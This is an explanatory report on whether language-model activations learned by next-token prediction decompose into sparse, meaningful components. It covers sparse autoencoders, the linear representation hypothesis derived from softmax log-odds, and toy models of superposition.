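# Can representations learned by next-token prediction be decomposed into meaningful sparse components?

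## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a kind of neural network. Developers first train them on next-token prediction, which means assigning high probability to the word or word piece that comes next in a text. The network represents each piece of text as vectors, which are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work internally, have proposed that each vector is close to a sum of a few parts drawn from a very large fixed stock, and that these parts have meanings a person can recognise, such as French text or an error in computer code.

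### What a next-token predictor computes

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per vocabulary token, which gives each position a starting vector, called the embedding. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the length d of these vectors ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

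The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020). A layer has two components. Its attention heads move information between positions: each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Its MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both components add their output to the vector they started from. With the normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

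h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the vector after that layer's attention step. The running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out the arithmetic in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. In training, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token, and an optimiser adjusts the matrices to reduce the average loss over a huge body of text. A model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often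 follows "Barack", so anything that depends on the wider context has to come from the layers.

That loss does not measure whether the internal vectors are readable. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. This would change the numbers in the vectors but not the loss, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything.

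Next-token training can favor MLP units that are harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, in which a network has one on-off unit and sees four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the unit switches on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to spread its guess over three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the unit switches on for both A and B, the network always has two candidates left, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the unit now mixes two unrelated kinds of text. This argument applies only to individual units, and interpretable parts might still exist in some other form.

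### Concepts, features and latents

An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. Most work on this question decomposes the residual stream vector, though researchers also decompose the outputs of MLPs and attention heads.

A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP, and its value is one of the outputs of the nonlinear function. Because the function acts on each number separately, the rotation argument fails for neurons, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. Often it responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. Because of polysemantic neurons, researchers turned to studying directions,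 which are fixed mixtures of many coordinates.

Three further nouns need keeping apart, and the literature often runs them together.

A concept is a property of text that a person can name, such as "is in French" or "mentions Rafael Nadal". It would exist even if no model did. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units that people have no words for. The narrower sense is the useful one for asking whether a model's parts are meaningful to us.

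A feature is a component that the model itself represents, but the term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) struggled to find a satisfactory definition. They considered three and worked with one, which is roughly a property that would have its own dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large model. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, and they deliberately don't assume that the structure is a single direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some features may not correspond to any human concept, because training pressure leads a model to learn whatever distinctions improve its predictions.

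A latent is one unit of a dictionary learned from activation vectors. It has a direction and, for each vector, an activation. The usual tool for learning latents is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active latents. An SAE returns latents whether or not the model has features, so finding a latent is very little evidence that the model has a matching feature. Many papers nonetheless call latents "features", as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does explicitly. A sentence such as "we found millions of features" then appears to answer this report's question. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests why the distinction matters: a latent labelled "coffee", the concept of coffee, and whatever the model really represents may be three different things.

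### The claim as a formula

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state the proposal in a form precise enough to test. Write x for an activation vector. Then

x ≈ z1·a1 + z2·a2 + ... + zM·aM

where a1 to aM are fixed directions, the same for every text, and the coefficients z1 to zM depend on the text. Each coefficient is the amount of one component present, and almost all of them are zero. Some versions also add a constant vector that is the same for every input.

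Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A vector that represents it well should encode that the text is about tennis, mentions Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal, concerns a championship match in England, and describes a decisive win. With invented numbers, the vector at the end of the headline might be 3.2 times a tennis direction, plus 2.5 times a Djokovic direction, 2.4 times a Nadal direction, and smaller amounts of a few others. The directions for algebraic geometry, Korean text and millions of other things would have coefficients of zero.

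"Sparse" describes that list of coefficients, not the activation vector, most of whose d entries are usually nonzero. M is typically far larger than d, which is possible because the directions need not be at right angles to each other. This crowding is called superposition. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million.

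The claim has four parts, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*The code is linear.* Each component has a fixed direction, and components combine by addition. The model may need many nonlinear steps to work out that a headline is about tennis. Only the map from features to the activation vector has to be linear, as Elhage and colleagues stress in their paper on superposition.

*The code is sparse.* A handful of components accounts for any one vector, although the stock of components is enormous.

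*The parts are meaningful.* A person can say what each component stands for, and the description holds up on new text.

*The model uses these components* when its later layers compute the prediction. A direction could perfectly track whether a text is about tennis without affecting any later computation.

Linearity and sparsity are each easy to achieve alone. Any list of d numbers is a weighted sum of d coordinate axes, so a linear formula always exists. A dictionary with a separate entry for every recorded vector would need only one nonzero coefficient each time, but it would explain nothing. Most of the interest of the claim is therefore in meaning and use, and in whether one moderately sized dictionary can have all four properties together.

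### What the evidence would have to look like

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that four separate achievements each need their own test: recovering structure, describing it, showing that the model computes with it, and putting it to practical use. Five kinds of evidence bear on the claim examined here.

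The sum has to reconstruct the vector. The simplest measure of this is explained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the sum reproduces. In the Claude 3 Sonnet work it was at least 65 percent, so up to 35 percent was unexplained. Even a small unexplained part might matter to the model's predictions, so researchers also replace the original vector with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure how much the prediction loss rises. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with the vector removed and 3.5 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction then recovers 4.5 of the 5.0 added by removing the vector, or 90 percent.

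A description of a latent has to predict when the latent activates. A label made up after reading the twenty texts that activate a latent most strongly is weak evidence, because a reader can find some label for almost any set of texts. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a description higher if it predicts which unseen texts will activate the latent and which will not, and higher still if its predictions remain accurate on hard negatives, which are texts chosen to resemble the concept without containing it. For a Wimbledon latent, hard negatives might be reports of other tennis tournaments or of football matches in London.

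Changing a component has to change the output in the way its description implies. Barez and colleagues divide this into three questions: whether removing the component removes the behaviour (necessity), whether the component alone can produce it (sufficiency), and whether other behaviour stays the same (specificity). If an experimenter replaces the original vector with an edited reconstruction, the model also loses whatever the reconstruction missed, so the measured effect includes both that loss and the edit. Adding only the change, (new zi − old zi)·ai, to the original vector avoids this problem.

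A good description does not guarantee such an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests this directly on Pythia, a family of open models trained only on next-token prediction. The experimenters trained SAEs at four points in two of these models and matched each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active. They took the 150 strongest matches at each point and tested whether subtracting the latent's contribution on fresh text hurt predictions of the matched token more than other predictions. Of the 405 latents they could compare with controls, 45 percent passed, compared with 0.5 percent of control latents with similar activity. The matched tokens clearly carried information about what the latents do, but more than half of these latents, though selected for their strong matches, showed no effect specific to their token that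 the test could detect.

Those control latents are an example of a fourth requirement, that results beat a suitable random baseline. A dictionary of random directions might reconstruct vectors fairly well, and an SAE trained on a network with random weights might still yield latents that look interpretable, because text itself is highly structured. A high score is evidence about learned representations only if such controls score lower.

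Finally, the components should be reproducible. If the directions belong to the model, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values should find largely the same ones. Researchers check this by matching each direction in one dictionary to the nearest direction in the other. Recurrence shows only that a direction is stable, not that its label is correct.

### What would follow, and what would refute it

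If all of this held, a model would encode concepts using a fixed set of components, only a few at a time. Researchers could catalogue the components, see which are active at a given word, and change the model's behavior by changing one of them. Bricken and colleagues proposed similar uses, including monitoring a network for a particular component and showing that the network relied on a given property of the data to produce an answer. They also asked whether models are composed of features "in some fundamental sense" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and did not choose between the two. If the components passed every test above, it would be much harder to argue that features are only a convenient description.

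A disappointing dictionary may only show that the SAE was poor, with too little data on rare concepts or a badly chosen level of sparsity. A failure that persists as the methods improve would be stronger evidence against the claim. For example, reconstructions might stay inaccurate until so many latents were active that the sum was no longer short. Dictionaries from trained models might do no better than random ones, or well-described latents might routinely have no effect on the output.

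Peng and colleagues prove that if an exact sparse dictionary exists, and texts combine its components freely enough, then no other dictionary can represent the same vectors with fewer components per vector, and any dictionary with fewer components in total must use at least twice as many for some vectors. From the same assumptions, they predict that even when dictionaries are imperfect, many components of a small one should reappear in every larger one, and dictionaries learned from different collections of text should overlap. These predictions allow a sharper test, because repeated runs that produced dictionaries with no components in common would be hard to reconcile with this version of the claim.

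Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear part, in which linear directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. A single well-established exception is enough to refute the strong version, but the weak version could be true even if there are many exceptions.

Evidence from purely pretrained models bears most directly on what next-token prediction produces, because pretraining is the stage at which a model learns only to predict the next token. Developers of chat models then train them further, typically on example conversations and on human ratings of the model's answers, and this can change the internal vectors. The one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues and the Pythia models are purely pretrained. Templeton and colleagues state that they studied the finetuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet, but that their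 method also works on the base model. Peng and colleagues ran their experiments on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so their results are even less direct evidence. Later training may make little difference to a direction for tennis, since pretraining text is full of tennis, but it is more likely to have shaped a direction for refusing a user's request.

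## How predicting the next token gives concepts directions

The rotation argument applies to single coordinates of the residual stream, but not to relations between vectors. If the difference between two vectors is parallel to the difference between two others, it stays parallel when all four are rotated together. Several groups have tried to derive such parallel differences from the prediction task, starting at the model's last step, which turns a vector into a list of probabilities.

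### From odds to directions

Write x for the text so far and f(x) for the vector that the last layer produces at the end of it. Each token y in the vocabulary has its own row in the output matrix, called its unembedding vector, g(y). The token's score is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which one gets by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. In this notation, which *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) also uses, the softmax is

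p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Z(x) is the same for all candidate tokens, so it cancels when one divides one token's probability by another's. Taking natural logarithms gives

f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = log [p(king|x) / p(queen|x)]

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the two words. This identity holds for any model with a softmax output, trained or not. Training moves the model's log-odds toward those in the text, because the loss is lowest when the two match.

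A small invented case shows how the odds can force two pairs of words to share a direction. Let the vectors have two coordinates, and take one context from a war story, with f = (2, 1), and one from a story set at court, with f = (−1, 2). The probabilities of four next words are:

| Next word | War story | Court story |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| queen | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| man | 0.45 | 0.02 |
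| woman | 0.05 | 0.06 |

"King" is nine times as likely as "queen" in the war story and a third as likely in the court story. If g(king) − g(queen) = (a, b), the identity requires 2a + b = log 9 and −a + 2b = −log 3. The only solution is a = log 3 ≈ 1.10 and b = 0. "Man" and "woman" have the same ratios in both contexts, so g(man) − g(woman) satisfies the same equations and is the same vector. By similar arithmetic, g(king) − g(man) and g(queen) − g(woman) both equal (−0.97, 0.32), so royalty has a direction too.

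Odds in real text don't match this exactly. If "king" were only five times as likely as "queen" in the war story, the king–queen difference would be (0.86, −0.12), about 8 degrees away from the man–woman difference. The more similarly contexts shift the odds of the two pairs, the closer to parallel the differences are. Chess commentary shifts the odds of "king" against "queen" for reasons unrelated to men and women.

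These directions are in the space of unembedding vectors, but the claim about sparse components concerns activation vectors such as f(x). The same identity applies to activations. Let x0 be an English sentence and x1 its French translation. The dot product of f(x1) − f(x0) with g(y) − g(y′) is the amount by which the change of language shifts the log-odds of y against y′. If translating a second sentence shifts the log-odds for every pair of tokens by the same amounts, its difference vector must equal the first one, provided the unembedding differences span the activation space. A concept therefore has a direction in activation space to the extent that it shifts next-token odds in the same way across texts.

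The loss does not fix the angles between such directions. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) notes that next-token prediction determines the vectors only up to an invertible linear map. Stretching or shearing all the context vectors leaves every probability the same if the unembedding vectors are changed to compensate. This keeps parallel differences parallel but does not preserve right angles. So if unrelated concepts lie at right angles in a trained model, something other than the loss has to explain it.

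### A model of text with concepts inside it

The king and queen example assumes that the odds match. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied when they would match and what happens when they don't. They describe text with hidden yes-or-no variables, one for each concept, which may depend on one another. Each combination of values corresponds to its own token, so the token determines the value of every concept. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, and the chance of "king" rather than "queen" depends only on the settled concepts.

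They call a concept linearly encoded if changing it from no to yes while holding all other concepts constant always moves the vector in the same direction, though perhaps by different distances. Their first theorem covers contexts that don't determine whether the concept is yes or no. If the log-odds of yes against no are the same in all such contexts, whatever values the other concepts take, then the unembedding differences for that concept are parallel, at least within the space those context vectors span. This condition holds when all the concepts are statistically independent.

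Independence is a strong assumption for language, where royalty and gender, or topic and tone, are correlated in many ways. The restriction to open contexts also limits what the theorem shows. If yes and no are equally likely whenever the context leaves a concept open, the log-odds are zero. The part of each difference that the theorem covers is then also zero, and zero vectors are parallel only trivially. The direction of such a concept would have to come from contexts that settle it.

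Jiang and colleagues' main result is that training on contexts that settle gender aligns the king–queen and man–woman differences. In their model, a context that settles gender as male gives "queen" a probability of exactly zero. A softmax cannot output zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores, which makes the vectors ever longer. Let v be g(king) − g(queen), w1 the vector of a context that settles gender as male, and w0 the vector of one that settles it as female. Training pushes v·w1 up and v·w0 down, much like training v as a classifier to tell the two contexts apart. Many directions of v would separate them, but earlier work had shown that gradient descent on this kind of problem converges to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The man–woman difference converges to the same direction because it has to separate the same two contexts.

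The proof covers a much simpler process than training a language model:

- Only two contexts are present, each of which settles the concept in question and nothing else.
- An exponential loss stands in for the full softmax loss.
- Each token and context has a free vector of its own, with no transformer to compute it.
- The vectors become parallel only in the limit of endless training.

In the first version of the theorem, the context vectors stay fixed. In a second version, training updates both the context and unembedding vectors, which start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths. The difference between the two context vectors then also lines up with the unembedding differences, which gives the concept a direction in activation space.

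Simulations suggest that the result does not depend on these simplifications. Jiang and colleagues generated data from three to seven concepts with random dependencies and trained models with as many dimensions as concepts to predict hidden values. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Differences for the same concept had an average similarity of at least 0.97 in every setting, both among unembedding vectors and among context vectors. The log-odds have no reason to match when the dependencies are random, so this result is evidence for the gradient-descent explanation. The directions for different concepts were also nearly at right angles, even when the concepts depended on each other in the data.

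The pattern was weaker in LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta. Jiang and colleagues used lists of word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", that Park and colleagues had assembled for 27 concepts in 2023. The differences between the paired words' vectors were partly aligned for pairs of the same concept and nearly at right angles for pairs of different concepts. Jiang and colleagues also averaged the differences between the context vectors of French and Spanish versions of sentences from translated books. As the theory predicts, this average was closer to the word-pair differences for related language concepts than to those for other concepts, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations. They suggest one reason may be that an abstract concept can need more than one dimension. Geometry derived from word co-occurrence can include circles and hierarchies, which would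 fit that explanation.

### Vectors as mixtures of log-probabilities

A second derivation describes the whole activation vector, not only differences between pairs. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, also assume hidden concepts, but allow each to have any finite number of values and do not require each token to reveal them. Let c be one complete combination of values, such as "French, formal, about tennis". The combination generates both the context and the next token, and once c is known, the context tells one nothing more about the token. Bayes' rule then gives, for any c,

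log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x,y)

The left side does not depend on c, so one can average the right side over all combinations, weighting each by how likely it is given the token y. The softmax supplies a second expression for log p(y|x), in terms of f(x)·g(y). Setting the two equal and subtracting the same equation for a reference token removes Z(x), and leaves one linear equation in f(x) for each remaining token. With d suitable tokens there are d equations, enough to solve for f(x):

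f(x) ≈ A[log p(c|x)] + b

The brackets hold a list of the log-probability of each combination of concepts, given the context. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The last term of the Bayes equation adds a remainder, and most of the conditions are there to make that remainder small.

The diversity condition requires the vocabulary to contain d + 1 tokens whose unembedding differences are linearly independent. This is the easiest condition to accept, because vectors that are initialized randomly and then trained are almost never exactly linearly dependent.

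*Approximate invertibility.* Given the context and the next token together, one combination of concepts must be almost certain.

*Similar tokens.* The chosen tokens must each suggest nearly the same concepts, and the more certain those concepts are, the smaller the differences must be.

*Coverage.* With the context known, swapping one of these tokens for another must hardly change the log-probability of any combination.

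The model must also predict the true probabilities, which requires unlimited data and a network flexible enough to use them. Liu and colleagues defend the condition on similar tokens by pointing out that one concept can give rise to many tokens, but concede that the condition is hard to verify. They do not discuss that it also weakens the signal. The entries of A come from differences between tokens in the concepts they suggest, so making those differences small shrinks the signal along with the remainder. The proof shows that the remainder shrinks, but not that it shrinks faster than the signal. It is safest to treat the formula as a good guess about the form of f(x) and to check how accurate its predictions are.

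The clearest prediction is that if two contexts differ in a single yes-or-no concept, and both make the value of every concept nearly certain, f(x1) − f(x0) should lie along a fixed direction for that concept. For example, if the probability of French is 0.001 in one context and 0.999 in the other, the log-probability of French rises by 6.9 and that of not-French falls by 6.9. A maps these changes to a step along the French direction. Adding that step to a vector should make the model behave as if the text were French. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the vector, should respond to the same direction. The formula would give a single explanation for these effects, which researchers had found separately.

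### The test on 27 concepts

Nobody can list all the concepts behind real text, so Liu and colleagues tested this prediction instead of the formula. They used the same 27 concepts as Jiang and colleagues, each with 4 to 228 word pairs. More than half concern grammar or word form, such as "accept" and "accepted", but the list also includes countries and capitals, gender, and translations. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the vectors of the paired words, and separately trained a linear classifier to distinguish the first words of the pairs from the second. If the prediction is right, each classifier's weight vector should line up with the difference vector for its own concept, but not with those for other concepts.

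They found roughly this in the LLaMA-2 and Pythia families, and later in Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. Using the same word pairs for both steps could have inflated the agreement, so they repeated the test, using half the pairs to compute the difference vectors and the other half to train the classifiers. The match persisted, but it did not appear when they shuffled the classifiers' labels.

This is decent evidence that these concepts have consistent directions at the final layer. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because a classifier that separates two groups of points will often point roughly from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, regardless of why the groups formed. Word pairs that each have one clear contrast are also an easy case for finding directions.

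Liu and colleagues' more informative test of sparse decomposition used sparse autoencoders. They trained four types, each with 32,768 latents, on final-layer vectors from three Pythia models. Two types allow a set number of active latents, one uses a penalty that changes during training, and the fourth, their own design, adds a component meant to capture relations between concepts. For each concept, they used the supervised classifier's output as an estimate of the concept's probability and looked for the latent that tracked it best. They measured the match by correlation, where 1 is perfect.

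On the largest model, Pythia-2.8b, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.70 for the two types with a set number of latents, 0.76 for the changing penalty and 0.77 for the new design. None of the four types averaged 0.8 or higher on any model. A correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40 percent of the variation unexplained. Scores varied widely between concepts. The new design scored 0.995 for the contrast between "he" and "his", but only 0.51 for things and their parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

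The test could overstate or understate how well the latents match the concepts. Choosing the best of 32,768 latents on a small set of words makes it easy to find high correlations by chance, and it is suspicious that the top score went to the one concept with only four word pairs. The scoring could also be too harsh, because it compares the exponential of a latent's activation with the concept's probability, which would penalize a latent that follows the log-probability perfectly but on a different scale. The SAEs were also small by current standards, with 200 million tokens of training text. The classifiers did find directions for the concepts, so these results show only that a dictionary learned without labels did not give most of these concepts a single latent that matched them closely.

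### Which tokens can follow

Jiang and Liu both start from assumed concepts. Christos Thrampoulidis and co-workers at the University of British Columbia instead start from a table of which tokens follow which contexts in the training text, and ask what arrangement of vectors training should produce from it. Most entries are zero. For example, after "She is excellent at her role as a", the next word could be "doctor" or "lawyer", but never "run".

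*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) holds the context vectors fixed and studies how gradient descent changes the unembedding vectors. If the data allow the loss to approach its minimum, the score differences among tokens that can follow a context converge to the log-odds found in the data, while the gap between those tokens and the ones that never follow it grows without limit. The gap grows because the unembedding vectors keep growing in the direction that gives the widest margin.

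*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) lets the context vectors vary too. The growing part of the scores comes to dominate, and it depends only on which tokens can follow each context, not on how often they do. Suppose "cat" follows one context 90 percent of the time and "dog" 10 percent, while another context has the reverse. The same two words can follow both contexts, so the context vectors grow in a shared direction, and the difference that sets the odds of "cat" versus "dog" becomes relatively small. In a simplified example, the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but (50, 1) and (50, −1) have one above 0.999. An SAE judged by explained variance might reproduce the large shared part well and still lose the small part that determines which of the two words is more likely.

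To check the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a simplified set of children's stories, with 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts, until its loss was almost at the theoretical minimum. The similarities between its vectors closely resembled those they had calculated from the table alone. However, the theory requires at least as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens. The small model met this requirement, with 128 dimensions for 104 words, but large language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

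*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extracts concepts from the same table using singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into a ranked series of patterns, each with an axis for the words and an axis for the contexts. In a toy set of sentences about animals and plants, the first axis separated animals from plants and the second separated mammals from other animals. The stronger patterns also appeared earlier in training. A two-layer transformer distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer properties, such as living in water, later.

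On simplified versions of real text, single axes mostly had no clear meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found interpretable groups, such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names, when they combined the signs of the top five to seven axes, for instance by collecting all words that are positive on the first axis and negative on the second. This fits poorly with the sparse picture because nearly every word has some value on every axis. The code is linear but dense, and the meaningful groups are regions of the space instead of separate directions. A sparse dictionary might still assign a direction to each group, but this derivation doesn't require it.

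A text of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so the training data usually contain only one next token for it. Theory predicts that, with enough training, the vectors for contexts with different next tokens then end up equally far apart, however similar the contexts' meanings. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied this in artificial languages. In the simplest, each input described a colour and a shape, and each of the eight combinations had its own label, so the labels did not indicate that a red circle and a red square share a colour. The vectors still grouped by shared colour and shape early in training. In the larger models, this structure later faded and the vectors moved towards the equal spacing that theory predicts.

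The shared structure generally faded most near the output and could remain visible in earlier layers. Large language models usually see most of their training text only a few times, so they may well stay in the early phase. If so, some of the structure people find in them comes from how networks learn and would be absent from the best possible solution to the prediction task.

### How far the argument reaches

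All the derivations that start from the softmax concern the final layer, because the formula contains no vectors from earlier layers. Researchers more often train SAEs on vectors from middle layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not extend to these layers, and that experiments have found linear concepts there that weaken or change before the output. The residual stream carries part of a middle-layer vector straight to the output, which gives some reason to expect similar directions in middle layers. But later layers also process that vector nonlinearly, and they could in principle use a concept that is not stored as a direction.

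The idealised optimum may also be out of reach. If a model represents each context with d numbers, the table of log-odds it can produce has rank at most d, which means that every row is a combination of the same d patterns. Real language may well need more patterns than that. The model would then have to approximate, and the proofs do not specify which concepts would keep clean directions. Nothing in the loss favours concepts that people would choose, either. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* gives a heuristic argument that next-token prediction should use some directions for an author's wording and style, because the beginning and the continuation of a text share them.

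The list in Liu and colleagues' formula also differs from a dictionary of concepts because it has an entry for every combination of concept values. Thirty yes-or-no concepts already need more than a billion entries. *Concept Component Analysis*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), derives a version with a separate entry for each value of each concept, so thirty concepts need only sixty. This requires a stronger assumption, that the context alone nearly settles the value of every concept. Many contexts do not, including "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Also, when there are more entries than dimensions, many different lists would produce the same vector f(x), so the entries can't be recovered from f(x) alone. The researchers therefore add a preference for sparse solutions, and the theorems that then guarantee a unique answer need further assumptions.

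That preference does not follow from the derivation, and log-probabilities fit it poorly. Take the concept that a passage is about Novak Djokovic. When this is certain, its probability is 1 and its log-probability is 0. In a recipe, the probability might be one in a million, which gives a log-probability of −13.8. Absent concepts therefore have the large entries, and nearly all concepts are absent from any given text. Adding a constant helps somewhat. If we add 13.8, the recipe scores 0 and a passage certainly about Djokovic scores 13.8. But in a tennis report that has not yet named any players, the probability is perhaps 5 percent, and the score would be 10.8. That is almost 80 percent of the full value for a concept that is probably absent. A single tennis report would then partly activate the concepts for hundreds of players at once.

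*Concept Component Analysis* deals with this by requiring the probabilities, rather than their logarithms, to be sparse. This is reasonable, because few concepts are likely in any one passage, but it is an assumption about language and about how to decompose the vectors. The softmax gives fairly strong reason to expect some concepts to have directions at the final layer, but much less reason to expect only a few of those directions to contribute to each vector.

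## How a model can hold more concepts than it has dimensions

A space with d dimensions can contain at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. If components had to be at right angles, a vector of 4,000 numbers could hold at most 4,000 of them, and no dictionary would need to be larger. Language models seem to need far more. Elhage and colleagues point out in their paper on superposition that these models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. With places, chemicals and software libraries included, the number of distinctions that would help predict text could easily reach the millions.

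Superposition gets around this limit by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d, so a space with a few thousand dimensions contains many more than d of them. The drawback is interference. A readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) sets two conditions for superposition. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder, meaning any procedure that turns the vector back into feature values, must recover each value to within a stated error. A model can have polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, without meeting these conditions. For example, two features can have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron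 axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features do not interfere.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions of length 1 can sit 120 degrees apart in a plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose each direction represents a feature whose value is never negative, and we read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. When only one feature is active, its readout equals its value and the other two readouts are negative. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then sets those two to zero and leaves the active feature's value unchanged.

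| Feature values | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, all the interference is negative and falls on inactive features, so the ReLU removes it and recovery is exact. When two features are equally active, each lowers the other's readout by half. The ReLU removes the false reading for the third feature but can't restore the lost strength of the other two. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, its readout becomes negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, as it is when nothing is active, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

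Sparsity makes these failures rare. If each of three features is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, about 3 percent of inputs activate exactly one feature and about 0.03 percent activate two or more.

A better decoder would also fix the second and third rows. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and any vector lies in only one of them. A decoder that searches for a non-negative sum of at most two directions would therefore find the right features at full strength. A linear decoder does worse than the ReLU decoder. Shi and colleagues analyze two on-off features that point in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, the ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of the variation in each, while the best linear decoder never recovers more than half. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

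### What small networks learn to do

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to see whether gradient descent finds arrangements like this one. Each input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of W is the direction for feature i, and the model uses it both to write the feature and to read it back. The loss is the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)² over all features, where the importance I_i stands for how much feature i would help with some real task.

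With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they were absent. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions, no matter how sparse the data was.

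The loss explains the difference. For the linear network it behaves like

Σ_i I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_j·W_i)²

Storing a feature lowers the first sum. Any overlap between two stored features, positive or negative, raises the second. Without the ReLU, this increase always outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature. With the ReLU, negative overlap adds no error on inputs with one active feature, and a slightly negative b removes the error from small positive overlaps. The negative b also lowers the output for the active feature, so the network makes its feature directions a little longer to compensate. When features are very sparse, most inputs with any active feature have only one, so overlap adds little error.

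To study the geometry, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature had:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

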